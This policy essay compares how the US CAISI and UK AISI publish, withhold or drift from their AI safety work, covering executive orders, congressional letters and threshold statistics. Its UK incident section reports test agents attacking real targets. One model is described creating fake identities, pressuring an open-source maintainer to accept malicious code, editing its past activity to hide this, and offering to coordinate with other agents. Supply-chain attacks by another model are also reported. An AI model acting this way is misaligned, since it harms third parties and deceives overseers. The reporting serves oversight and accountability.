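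Executive Order 14409, as issued by the White House, makes the government's early access to covered frontier models subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and protection for intellectual property. Officials can still use what they learn. Their promise of confidentiality is to the company, which can release them from it at any time.

A superior can order staff not to publish without a legal finding of harm. The order can cover every report or a single paragraph, and staff may still share results inside government unless it forbids that too. The person who gave the order, or anyone higher up, can withdraw it. Congress could require publication, but Transformer notes that the centre's responsibilities are not codified in law, so Congress would have to create the duty first.

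A body may also choose not to publish a result. Its director might think the result is too preliminary, or might not want to embarrass a company that gives the body access to models. A new director could reverse that decision soon afterward.

More than one reason for secrecy can apply to the same report. If a company waives confidentiality but the NSA has classified the score, the score stays secret.

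### The American record

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| 11 May | The announcement has gone from the department's website |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told the centre to stop publishing model assessments |
| 17 July | NIST releases the assessment of GLM-5.2 |
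| 23 July | NIST releases an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 |
| 3 August | The White House confirms that it has finished the testing framework, but does not release it |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | The centre releases a draft on measuring uplift |

The May announcement was public for less than a week. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), visitors first got a message that the page did not exist, and the link later sent them to the centre's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Journal's sources attributed the removal to the White House. An order from above, perhaps to avoid pre-empting the president, is a more likely explanation than secrecy, since reporters had already covered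 the agreements and Microsoft had described its own in public.

The June request came from officials including Cairncross, whose influence over testing was growing. The Journal's story, reprinted by Hindustan Times, uses both "asked" and "told" to describe the request. The difference matters because Cairncross does not run the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary could presumably have objected. The halt was to last while officials implemented the order, and the centre could still test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross, but her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the request.

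### What appeared after the halt

NIST's site shows that the centre published two model assessments after the Journal's report. According to CAISI (2026), the centre finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The document gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release.

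Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 a week before. The evaluators had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST updated the page on 12 August. The assessment also appears on UK AISI's blog, so an American order alone could not have kept it from the public.

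This is inconsistent with a complete halt to model assessments from June onwards. It also contradicts the Associated Press's November report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, if the report means that the centre had published nothing since June. The centre had also helped to write the October practices on runaway agents, and it released its draft on uplift sixteen days after the report.

The halt may have ended early or covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. A rule against reports on American models is the most natural guess, because both July reports are about Chinese models. But the centre is not known to have published a separate report on an American model since 2024, so such a rule would have banned something the centre had apparently already stopped doing. The Associated Press could also be describing the months after August, when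 no further assessment of a particular model is known to have come out.

Officials can also leave something out of a report they publish. The centre's 2025 study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered censorship, but neither July report does. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called this a "refusal to publish". He may be right, but the centre might not have tested for censorship, since the Kimi K3 work took a week and covered only hacking. The AI Action Plan calls for officials to publish findings on censorship "as appropriate".

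The reported halt did not extend to the rest of NIST. In August, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to designing evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### The unreleased framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, the deadline set in the June order. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

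Companies were due to get a briefing the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites sources saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Both reports can be true if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also noted that firms without an invitation might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read.

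The order classifies the process for measuring hacking ability, but not the framework for giving the government access to models. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish unclassified material. The official said the criteria for covered models would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. At least part of the secrecy was therefore a choice, which the White House could reverse without declassifying anything. It still had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

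### What members of Congress asked

The first known letter from Congress about the halt is dated 26 June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions. In it, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the NSA's role and praised its expertise. He argued for openness on commercial grounds, saying that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

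Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) sent a broader letter to six senior officials on 3 August. They wanted to know what standards the government uses to restrict a model, who evaluates the risk, how a company can appeal and whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two days later Jim Banks, another Republican, sent the treasury secretary questions about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

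Khanna's letter of 13 August was the most direct. He asked the commerce secretary to justify, by 1 September, the removal of the agreements page and the block on model assessments, though no one is obliged to reply to a letter from individual members of Congress.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping findings secret depends on four premises:

1. Details of the tests would help attackers.
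2. A published threshold would help developers to get round it.
3. Companies show the government more when they trust it to keep quiet.
4. Officials who receive secret findings use them well.

Publishing test details carries real risks. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) opposes the secrecy but acknowledges that an adversary could use the benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Published questions can also end up in the next model's training data. These risks justify hiding the questions, but not the scores. CAISI keeps its PortBench programming test private and still publishes the results. Its July report on GLM-5.2 also included the hacking scores of three American models, including Mythos Preview, so someone in government thought those scores were safe to release.

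A developer who knows the threshold might train a model to score just below it without making the model much less dangerous. Keeping the threshold secret may not prevent this, because the June order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". If they do, the companies best placed to exploit the threshold will know it, while hospitals, journalists and foreign governments will not.

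The premise about companies is harder to dismiss because the scheme is voluntary. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre after it published joint tests of American models in 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI was urging officials to preserve the centre's power. But those reports may not have embarrassed anyone, so they are weak evidence of how a company would react to a report that its model was dangerous.

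Nobody outside government can check the last premise while the findings stay secret. The centre's apparent lack of influence on the June export controls is some reason to doubt it.

### The case against it

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. On the hacking test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in the first of the centre's two July reports and 24 per cent in the second. The reports do not explain the difference, which may come from a change in the set-up. It is too small to alter the main conclusion, but because both reports were published, readers can see it and ask about it. Outsiders could not notice a similar gap between two classified tests, just as they could not see why the NSA had chosen the constants in a NIST encryption standard.

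Secrecy also deprives legislators of evidence. Hickok points out that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. She slightly overstates the problem, because the intelligence committees can demand secret briefings under other laws. But most members of Congress do not sit on those committees, and those who do cannot use what they learn in open debate on a bill.

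When test results are secret, the public also cannot tell whether officials followed the testers' advice. Suppose the centre warned against releasing a model and the White House allowed it anyway. The White House might have had good reasons, but voters could not judge them, and the centre might be blamed for a decision it had opposed. If officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently because one company's model was more dangerous, they could not prove it without publishing the results.

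The senators add that unexplained restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They mention that an unnamed Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. If they mean Z.ai, its release of GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension could also have raised the price.

### A model just below the line

Suppose the classified threshold is 60 points on a hacking test, and a new model scores 58. The government therefore does not designate it a covered frontier model, and its developer releases it the next day. A month later, criminals use it to break into a hospital's computer network.

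The score has a standard error of 3 points, about the same as on some of the centre's own tests. The threshold is therefore two-thirds of a standard error above the score:

(60 − 58) / 3 ≈ 0.67

If the errors follow a bell curve and the testers know nothing else about the model, there is about a 25 per cent chance that its true ability is above 60. The designation "not covered" shows none of this uncertainty.

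The developer might also have asked about several versions. The order lets companies find out whether models "under development" qualify, and does not limit how often they ask. Suppose the true ability of every version is 62, so each has a 25 per cent chance of scoring below 60 by luck. If the developer submits four versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

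1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

The NSA could prevent this by combining the results, but only NSA staff and a few other officials would know whether it did.

Keeping the score secret gives little protection against the criminals, because once the model is on sale they can learn what it can do by trying it. The hospital has more to gain from the score, because its security staff might fix old flaws faster if they knew that a model this capable had just become available.

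The threshold is more worth protecting, since it may apply to many later models. But a government that publishes both scores and designations will eventually reveal it. If a model that scored 58 was not covered and one that scored 61 was, people can tell that the threshold is between those scores.

The developer would probably prefer that nobody heard about the near miss. If the government announced it on release day, the company might not submit its next model. This seems to me the strongest argument for secrecy in this example, but it supports a delay or a careful summary better than permanent silence.

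After the attack, a legislator asks whether the government knew about the danger. An official can truthfully answer that the model did not meet the threshold. The legislator still does not know how close the model came, how many versions the NSA tested or whether another agency had advised against release.

### Partial remedies

An unclassified summary could state that the model fell short of the threshold by less than the margin of error. That would have warned the hospital without revealing the test, although it would give attackers and rivals a rough idea of the threshold. The main weakness is that the officials who made the decision would also write the summary and might leave out the awkward part about the margin.

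Delayed release would make the score and the method public after, say, six months. By then newer models would probably have overtaken this one, and the company would have less to lose. Security researchers often do something similar with software flaws, waiting to publish so that the maker has time to fix them. The report would come too late for the hospital, but in time to show that the threshold was too high. The delay needs a fixed end date. The June halt was to last until officials had implemented an order, and people can disagree for a long time about when that has happened.

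Outsiders with security clearances, such as university scientists, could examine the test before anyone relies on it. They might notice that the NSA was treating four attempts as four separate models. The senators' question about independent experts suggests this kind of review. But reviewers depend on the agency for access, and if they find a serious fault, they may be unable to explain it in public. They would be more useful if they could at least say publicly whether they agreed with the threshold and whether the agency had shown them everything they asked for.

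The centre could also publish a list of its completed evaluations, with the reason for withholding any report. To protect unreleased models, it could list each evaluation only after the model's launch. The reason given for withholding a report might be that the NSA had classified the results, that the company had refused permission, that a named official had ordered it, or that the director thought the work unfinished. The list would contain no test questions or scores, and it would have shown which reports the June request stopped.

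## Whether outputs have drifted from stated safety goals

How much a body publishes does not by itself show whether it is doing the work it promised. NIST drifted from its stated goals when it recommended a suspect random number generator for eight years, although nobody had authorised a change in those goals. It is harder to test whether the AI safety bodies have drifted from theirs, but two old studies of bureaucracy suggest what to look for.

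### How an organisation loses its purpose

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how following a rule can replace the purpose behind it, which he called the displacement of goals. An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for keeping to the rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them to cases that nobody had in mind. The discipline that usually makes the office efficient then causes it to fail in these cases.

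One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five consecutive years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

Philip Selznick described a different danger in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams and developed a poor region of the American South. It needed local support, so it ran much of its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. This protected the agency from powerful opponents. But the colleges' allies gained influence inside the agency, and it gave up part of its conservation policy, including a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs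 in public ownership.

Selznick used the term co-optation for cases where an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat, and the outsiders change what it does. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015), a reprinted talk, warns against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals. That wording accepts some compromise, since an agency without allies may not survive to pursue any goal.

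An AI safety body could drift from its stated safety goals in two ways. Its evaluators might keep running a standard test after models have become too capable for it. The body might also come to depend on the companies that give it models or the security agencies that give it classified information, and so avoid work that annoys them.

### What does not count as drift

An elected government may change its goals. When a minister openly drops a subject, a body that stops working on it is following instructions, and the minister is responsible for the result. This makes the definition of drift rather narrow. A government could even avoid any finding of drift by rewriting the goals whenever the outputs changed, so it matters whether the announcement came before or after the change in outputs.

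Outputs may also change because evaluators have learned something. If hacking tests displace other work just after a model has broken into a practice network unaided, the evaluators have probably noticed a growing danger. There is usually evidence of the reason for this kind of change, such as a test result or an incident shortly beforehand.

Lack of money can also cause lasting gaps between a body's stated goals and its work, but those gaps should shrink as its budget grows. If its staff doubles and it still does nothing about a subject in its founding text, lack of money becomes a weaker explanation.

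### The argument in four premises

The claim that routines and bargaining have moved these bodies away from safety needs four premises:

1. The body declared a goal of reducing some harm from AI.
2. Its outputs have departed from that goal.
3. Routines or bargaining caused the departure.
4. The departure makes people less safe.

A public document with a clear date can establish what a body's stated goal was. To show that the body's outputs have drifted from that goal, a critic needs to count them over more than one slow year, and ideally know something about its unpublished work.

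The cause of any drift is harder to establish. Good evidence would be a draft that another agency cut, or a test that evaluators kept using when they had reason to know it no longer worked. A critic would also have to rule out a minister's order, new information and lack of money as explanations.

Showing that drift has made people less safe requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the body had done the neglected work. This means identifying a danger that the work would probably have revealed, and a company or official who would have acted on the finding. A body could abandon a stated goal without causing harm if another agency had taken over the work or if the work had been useless.

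### The British institute's record under its new name

The British institute is the better test of the argument because its new name suggested a new purpose and it publishes enough for outsiders to check. Its current mission, according to the government page *AI Security Institute*, is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks.

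Peter Kyle described the renaming in two ways. According to Fortune (2025), he called the changes "the logical next step", which sounds like a new direction. But he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". If so, the institute's research should have looked much the same after the renaming.

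UK AISI's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026. Twenty-five came before the renaming on 14 February 2025 and 72 after it. The table leaves out 18 posts, nine from each period, that mainly announce partnerships, grants, jobs or events, or review the institute's progress. Each of the other 79 appears once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Posts about models cheating on tests count as evaluation method, as they did for the American documents.

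| Main subject | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | 16 |
| Alignment and control | 2 | 15 |
| Hacking | 1 | 9 |
| Influence on people and society | 1 | 7 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Crime, such as fraud and child abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Several risks, or AI in general | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 63 |

Control researchers look for ways to supervise models that might not do what their developers intend. Alignment and control are the subjects a narrow security body would be most likely to drop, since the problems they address can arise without a criminal or foreign power. The institute instead published much more about them. Its work included a test of whether models can copy themselves to other machines, methods for detecting a model that deliberately underperforms, and a study of whether models would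 sabotage safety research.

Between the renaming and the end of 2025, the institute published seven posts on alignment and control and none mainly about hacking. Its nine later posts on hacking all appeared more than a year after the renaming. By then models were improving quickly at cyberattacks, so the institute was probably responding to what it found rather than to its new name. But the new name could have had a delayed effect, because a research project can take a year to finish.

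Some posts could go in more than one row. Three of those under alignment and control concern agents that misbehaved during hacking tests, and moving them would leave twelve posts in each row. The earlier period also has too few posts for percentages to mean much. Even so, the table would not be evidence that the institute abandoned its work on loss of control under any reasonable sorting.

A blog post may represent a week's work or a year's, so it helps to look at funding as well. In February 2026 UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It puts the total funding at £27 million, including contributions from partners. This suggests that the institute has not lost interest in alignment.

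The institute also continued its original function of informing the public. In December 2025 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which used two years of evaluations to explain in plain language how AI was developing.

Output on chemistry and biology matches the stated goals less closely. Kyle put chemical and biological weapons first in his list of serious risks, but the only two posts mainly about them appeared on the same day in October 2026, twenty months later. A general post in May 2024 also covered chemical and biological tests. The small number of posts does not show that the institute neglected the subject. It tests for these dangers with the defence ministry's science laboratory and has good reason to keep the details private, so outsiders cannot tell how much work it has done.

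The institute may also have drifted from its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In August 2024 it announced a series of projects on them, focused on loss of control. Its last post filed under safety cases came out four days before it was renamed. No minister is known to have ordered a stop. A post in May 2025 still included a safety case for safeguards against misuse, and the institute's later research on control deals with many of the same dangers. It may have found a more practical way to study them.

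### What it found in Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview using hacking puzzles and multi-step attacks on simulated networks (cyber ranges). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" in a field where models were already improving rapidly.

A month later the institute tested a newer version. It completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to the institute's post as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, but one success is enough to show that a model can complete the range.

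The institute also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, defined as the time a person would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. That change raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. UK AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but said it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

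These results easily fit the word "security" in the institute's name. Its test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, is more relevant to the question of drift. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The institute tested whether Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack.

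UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. The attacks took place in simulations, so the result is weak evidence of how often the public version would do the same on the real internet. But it suggests that the newer model was more prone to exceeding its instructions.

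OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model, acknowledges the limits of its alignment tests. A change added on 9 September says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This makes it useful for an outside body to look for failures in other settings, as the British institute was doing nineteen months after its renaming.

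### When the institute's own tests went wrong

An incident in the institute's own laboratory is the best evidence that routines can work against safety. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

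AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions, which evaluators found in ten of the exercise's 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left.

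Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. The access was meant to let them download tools and give them the same opportunities as a human attacker. The risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and the institute admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations.

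This is close to what Merton described. Open internet access was a sensible way to make hacking tests realistic, but staff kept it after more capable models had made it dangerous. But the routine was only part of the cause. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

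The institute found no resulting harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Although its job is to reduce risks from AI, it had exposed strangers to one, and that danger was more concrete than anything in the argument about blog posts and mandates.

The institute changed its routine after the episode, so the episode does not amount to drift. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It published an update on the security changes on 1 October, and three weeks later a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

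The institute's 35-page technical report makes it hard to believe that the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. Some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. A stunt would not have required the institute to publicise its own mistakes or explain itself to GitHub, which hosted the project.

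### Critics of the narrower focus

The institute's clearest departure from its 2023 goals was to stop covering bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts said the government was moving away from safety towards national security. One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025). AI Now (2025), an American research institute, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

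Kyle announced the change and told Parliament about it, so it was a minister's decision and not drift. Critics can reasonably reply that this makes no difference to people harmed by a biased model. An example would be a frontier model that gives worse medical advice to some groups than to others.

The critics' case depends on how much work the institute gave up. The 2023 policy paper promised to study biased outputs, but none of the 25 posts from before the renaming is mainly about bias. The institute may have done some of this work inside broader tests or planned to start it later. On the public record, though, the renaming ended a promise to study bias more than any existing work on it.

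It is less clear whether anyone else took over the promise. Kyle pointed to his department's programmes on fairness and AI assurance, but neither sounds like a replacement for a team that can test an unreleased frontier model. In July 2026 a new prime minister also broke up the department. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, names the parts of government that will take over AI strategy and the institute, but mentions neither programme.

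Other critics thought the original goals were too broad. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, says that for some people "AI safety" had stretched to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. A small technical body that rules on such questions may lose the trust of half the country, and with it the ability to warn about weapons. It also has few staff to spare. These are good reasons to leave some harms to other organizations, provided there are some that can handle them.

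The same group expected the renamed institute to limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyberattacks and fraud. That prediction now looks wrong. A model that attacks an open-source project on its own initiative has no human perpetrator in the usual sense. The institute has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, whether models disclose that they are AI when users ask, and how AI affects productivity at work. UK AISI currently lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

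UK AISI says that its main risk areas are those that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, and that the list may change. These conditions set a rather uneven boundary. Persuasion could qualify if it affected an election. Discrimination might cause widespread harm without threatening national security, so the national security condition is the main reason it is excluded.

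AI Now's concern about defence is harder to check against the blog. If the institute advised the Ministry of Defence on how to use a frontier model, that advice would probably never appear there.

### Why the American centre looks different

The British institute published 79 posts, between four and five times as many as the 17 documents the American centre published over a similar period. The institute's much larger staff and budget may be enough to explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because a blog post is usually much shorter than a NIST guideline.

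Resources explain the choice of subjects less well. About a fifth of the British posts concern alignment and control, compared with one of the 17 American documents. If both bodies covered these subjects at the same rate, and the documents were random draws, one or fewer of the 17 would concern them about 9 per cent of the time, so the difference is only suggestive.

The two bodies differ more sharply in how they treat American models. In 2026 the British institute published separate findings on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra, while the American centre is not known to have published a separate report on any American model since 2024. The American centre had carried out dozens of evaluations that it kept private, and writing up a finished test costs far less than running it, so a lack of money for testing cannot be the reason.

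Political leadership explains this better. American officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing assessments, and Hindustan Times reports that the section on AI threats in a June 2026 national security memorandum mentions security officials but not the centre. No comparable British instruction is known. The institute has worked under three prime ministers from at least two parties, and most of its research continued after each change. A change of government therefore need not disrupt such a body, as long as the new ministers want its results published.

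This does not fully explain the American centre's silence in early 2025, before the halt. Its founding order was revoked that January and it received no new instructions until June, so some delay was natural. But those instructions did not require it to stop reporting on American models.

Whether the centre has drifted by publishing no findings for two years depends on which texts it is judged against. Its current tasks require it to evaluate models, not to publish the results, so it may have kept to the letter of those tasks while giving up part of their value to the public. The founding texts put more weight on spreading good practice, which makes the lack of publication harder to justify. An unpublished order from a senior official is also a poor way to authorise a change, because nobody outside can hold the official to it.

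The host departments explain little of the contrast. For most of this period the British institute belonged to a science ministry that, like the US Department of Commerce, wanted AI to bring economic growth. It moved to the Cabinet Office only in July 2026. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, thinks the old ministry "made sense", but it is too early to tell how the ministry's break-up has affected the AI institute's work.

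A more useful difference may be how each body was organised within its host. The British institute, which calls itself "a startup in government", began with few inherited procedures. The American centre developed inside an agency that tends to publish drafts, collect comments and revise. This could explain why so much British work consists of quick reports on particular models, while American output leans towards methods and guidelines.

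Britain also has more room for candour because most of the leading developers are American. A damaging report would do less harm to a British minister than to an American official whose job is to promote those companies. Still, British ministers want the companies' investment, and the institute needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

### How far companies explain the outputs

Pressure from companies could produce the same patterns as routines and bargaining. An evaluator might leave out a finding because a developer objected, and to outsiders this would look like ordinary bureaucratic caution. Iyer calls this worry "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Capture is especially hard to avoid here because the bodies need good relations with companies to get any access.

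The British institute has close ties to AI companies. It has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, works with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models, and published a study of data poisoning jointly with Anthropic. Its early staff included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Selznick studied this kind of relationship, in which an organisation gets something essential from its partners and gives them influence in return.

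The 2026 record is evidence against the simplest version of capture. The incident report named the models responsible and described how one of them tried to deceive real people. The Astra findings were unflattering to OpenAI and came out less than four weeks after the company began releasing the model. A captured body would probably have withheld at least one of these.

Subtler influence is still possible. A report that a model is extremely good at hacking is a warning, but it also shows customers that the model is very capable, so developers may not mind it. None of the 97 titles and summaries on the institute's blog names a Google model, although several name models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. Google's models may have been less worrying, they may have been included in tests of several models at once, or Google may have been less willing to see results published. The blog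 doesn't show which explanation is correct.

In the United States, the companies wanted different things. While officials were restricting the centre in June 2026, OpenAI was talking to the administration about preserving the centre's power, according to the unnamed sources in Hindustan Times. OpenAI also publicly called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's ability to do sophisticated tests and its relationships with leading companies.

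OpenAI may have defended the centre because it thought good testing made AI safer, but it also had a commercial reason. Analysts quoted in the same story thought security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. Developers are more comfortable being tested by a civilian centre that depends on voluntary agreements than by the NSA. A company that already has a good relationship with the centre also gains an advantage over rivals if the centre becomes more important.

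Whatever OpenAI's motive, its support did not prevent the halt, which is some evidence that the leading developers did not control the centre. Individual business leaders seem to have had more success with their phone calls to Trump and Bessent in May and June. On the evidence so far, companies have had more visible success in changing the rules for testing than in changing test results.

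## Whether another host department or legal footing would change outputs

The British and American bodies published very different work while both belonged to departments that wanted economic growth, so moving a body to another department might not, on its own, change its work much. US legislators are considering such a move for the American centre, along with laws that would make it permanent.

A host department affects a body's mandate, routines and bargaining position. Ministers write or reinterpret the mandate. The department's rules on hiring, secrecy and publication become the body's routines, and its minister defends the body's findings when other departments disagree.

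A body's legal footing is the source of its authority, which may be a minister's announcement, a president's order or a statute. A minister can rewrite an announcement quickly, but changing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. A statute can also grant powers that an announcement can't, such as a right to see companies' models. Having a statute probably affects a body's routines less than its powers, because the same people usually go on running the same tests.

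### Five other designs

| Body | Host | Legal footing | A characteristic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry | Government announcement of January 2025; no separate legal existence | French-language testing in a joint exercise with other institutes |
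| Japan: AI Safety Institute | An information technology agency under the industry ministry, with a council of ministries | Government decision of 2024 | Guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them in tests |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute | Launched in November 2024; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | A research consortium with 24 companies, universities and other organisations |
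| Canada: AI Safety Institute | The industry department | Government programme | Research grants, partly through the research charity CIFAR |
| European Union: AI Office | The European Commission's technology directorate | The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | A code of practice for developers of those models |

These outputs mostly resemble what each host already did. The Japanese agency had long given companies practical advice on computer security, and its AI institute writes guides. The Korean institute belongs to a research organisation and began by recruiting research partners. Allison's routines explanation predicts this, though none of these countries has many frontier developers, so there were fewer local models to test.

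France comes closest to an experiment in changing an institute's host. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations, lists the French body as an evaluation centre run by Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. A few months later, the government put both under INESIA, together with the national cybersecurity agency and a team of digital experts. The laboratories stayed the same, but a security secretariat began coordinating them. INESIA's announced tasks were to analyse risks to national security, support AI regulation, and evaluate how well models perform. Only the first sounds like a security agency's work, so the new host did not narrow the institute's programme to security, at least on paper.

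Japan's council lets ministries settle disagreements before the institute publishes anything. That may spare the institute public quarrels, but a guide that a dozen ministries can accept is unlikely to criticise a company that any of them favours.

The AI Office is better evidence that legal footing matters. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to meet their legal duties. The safety chapter requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These companies therefore have to examine loss of control even if it doesn't interest them. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

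Legal power did not give the AI Office expertise, however. In a brief, the Centre for Future Generations found that the office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than three months after launching in 2024. The British institute had published its first progress report and hired people with long experience at frontier laboratories within 81 days. The Centre also doubted that companies would readily trust an evaluator that could punish them. It wrote this before the office's enforcement powers took effect, and those powers are still too new to show whether it was right.

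Seven cases, counting Britain and America, cannot prove much about whether a body's host department or legal footing changes what it produces. Suppose one of the seven were far more secretive than the rest. Even if the host had no influence, there would be a one-in-seven chance that it was INESIA, the only one under a security secretariat. The bodies also differ in budget, age, legal powers and whether their country has leading AI developers. Treating each of these four differences as yes-or-no gives sixteen combinations, at least nine of which have no example.

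### A network for measurement

Most of these bodies also work through the international network that governments announced in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST lists a joint document from the network on good practices and open questions in measurement. Earlier in 2025, its members tested models in ten languages, including French, Japanese and Korean. A single institute would have struggled to do this well, since few have staff who can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili or Telugu.

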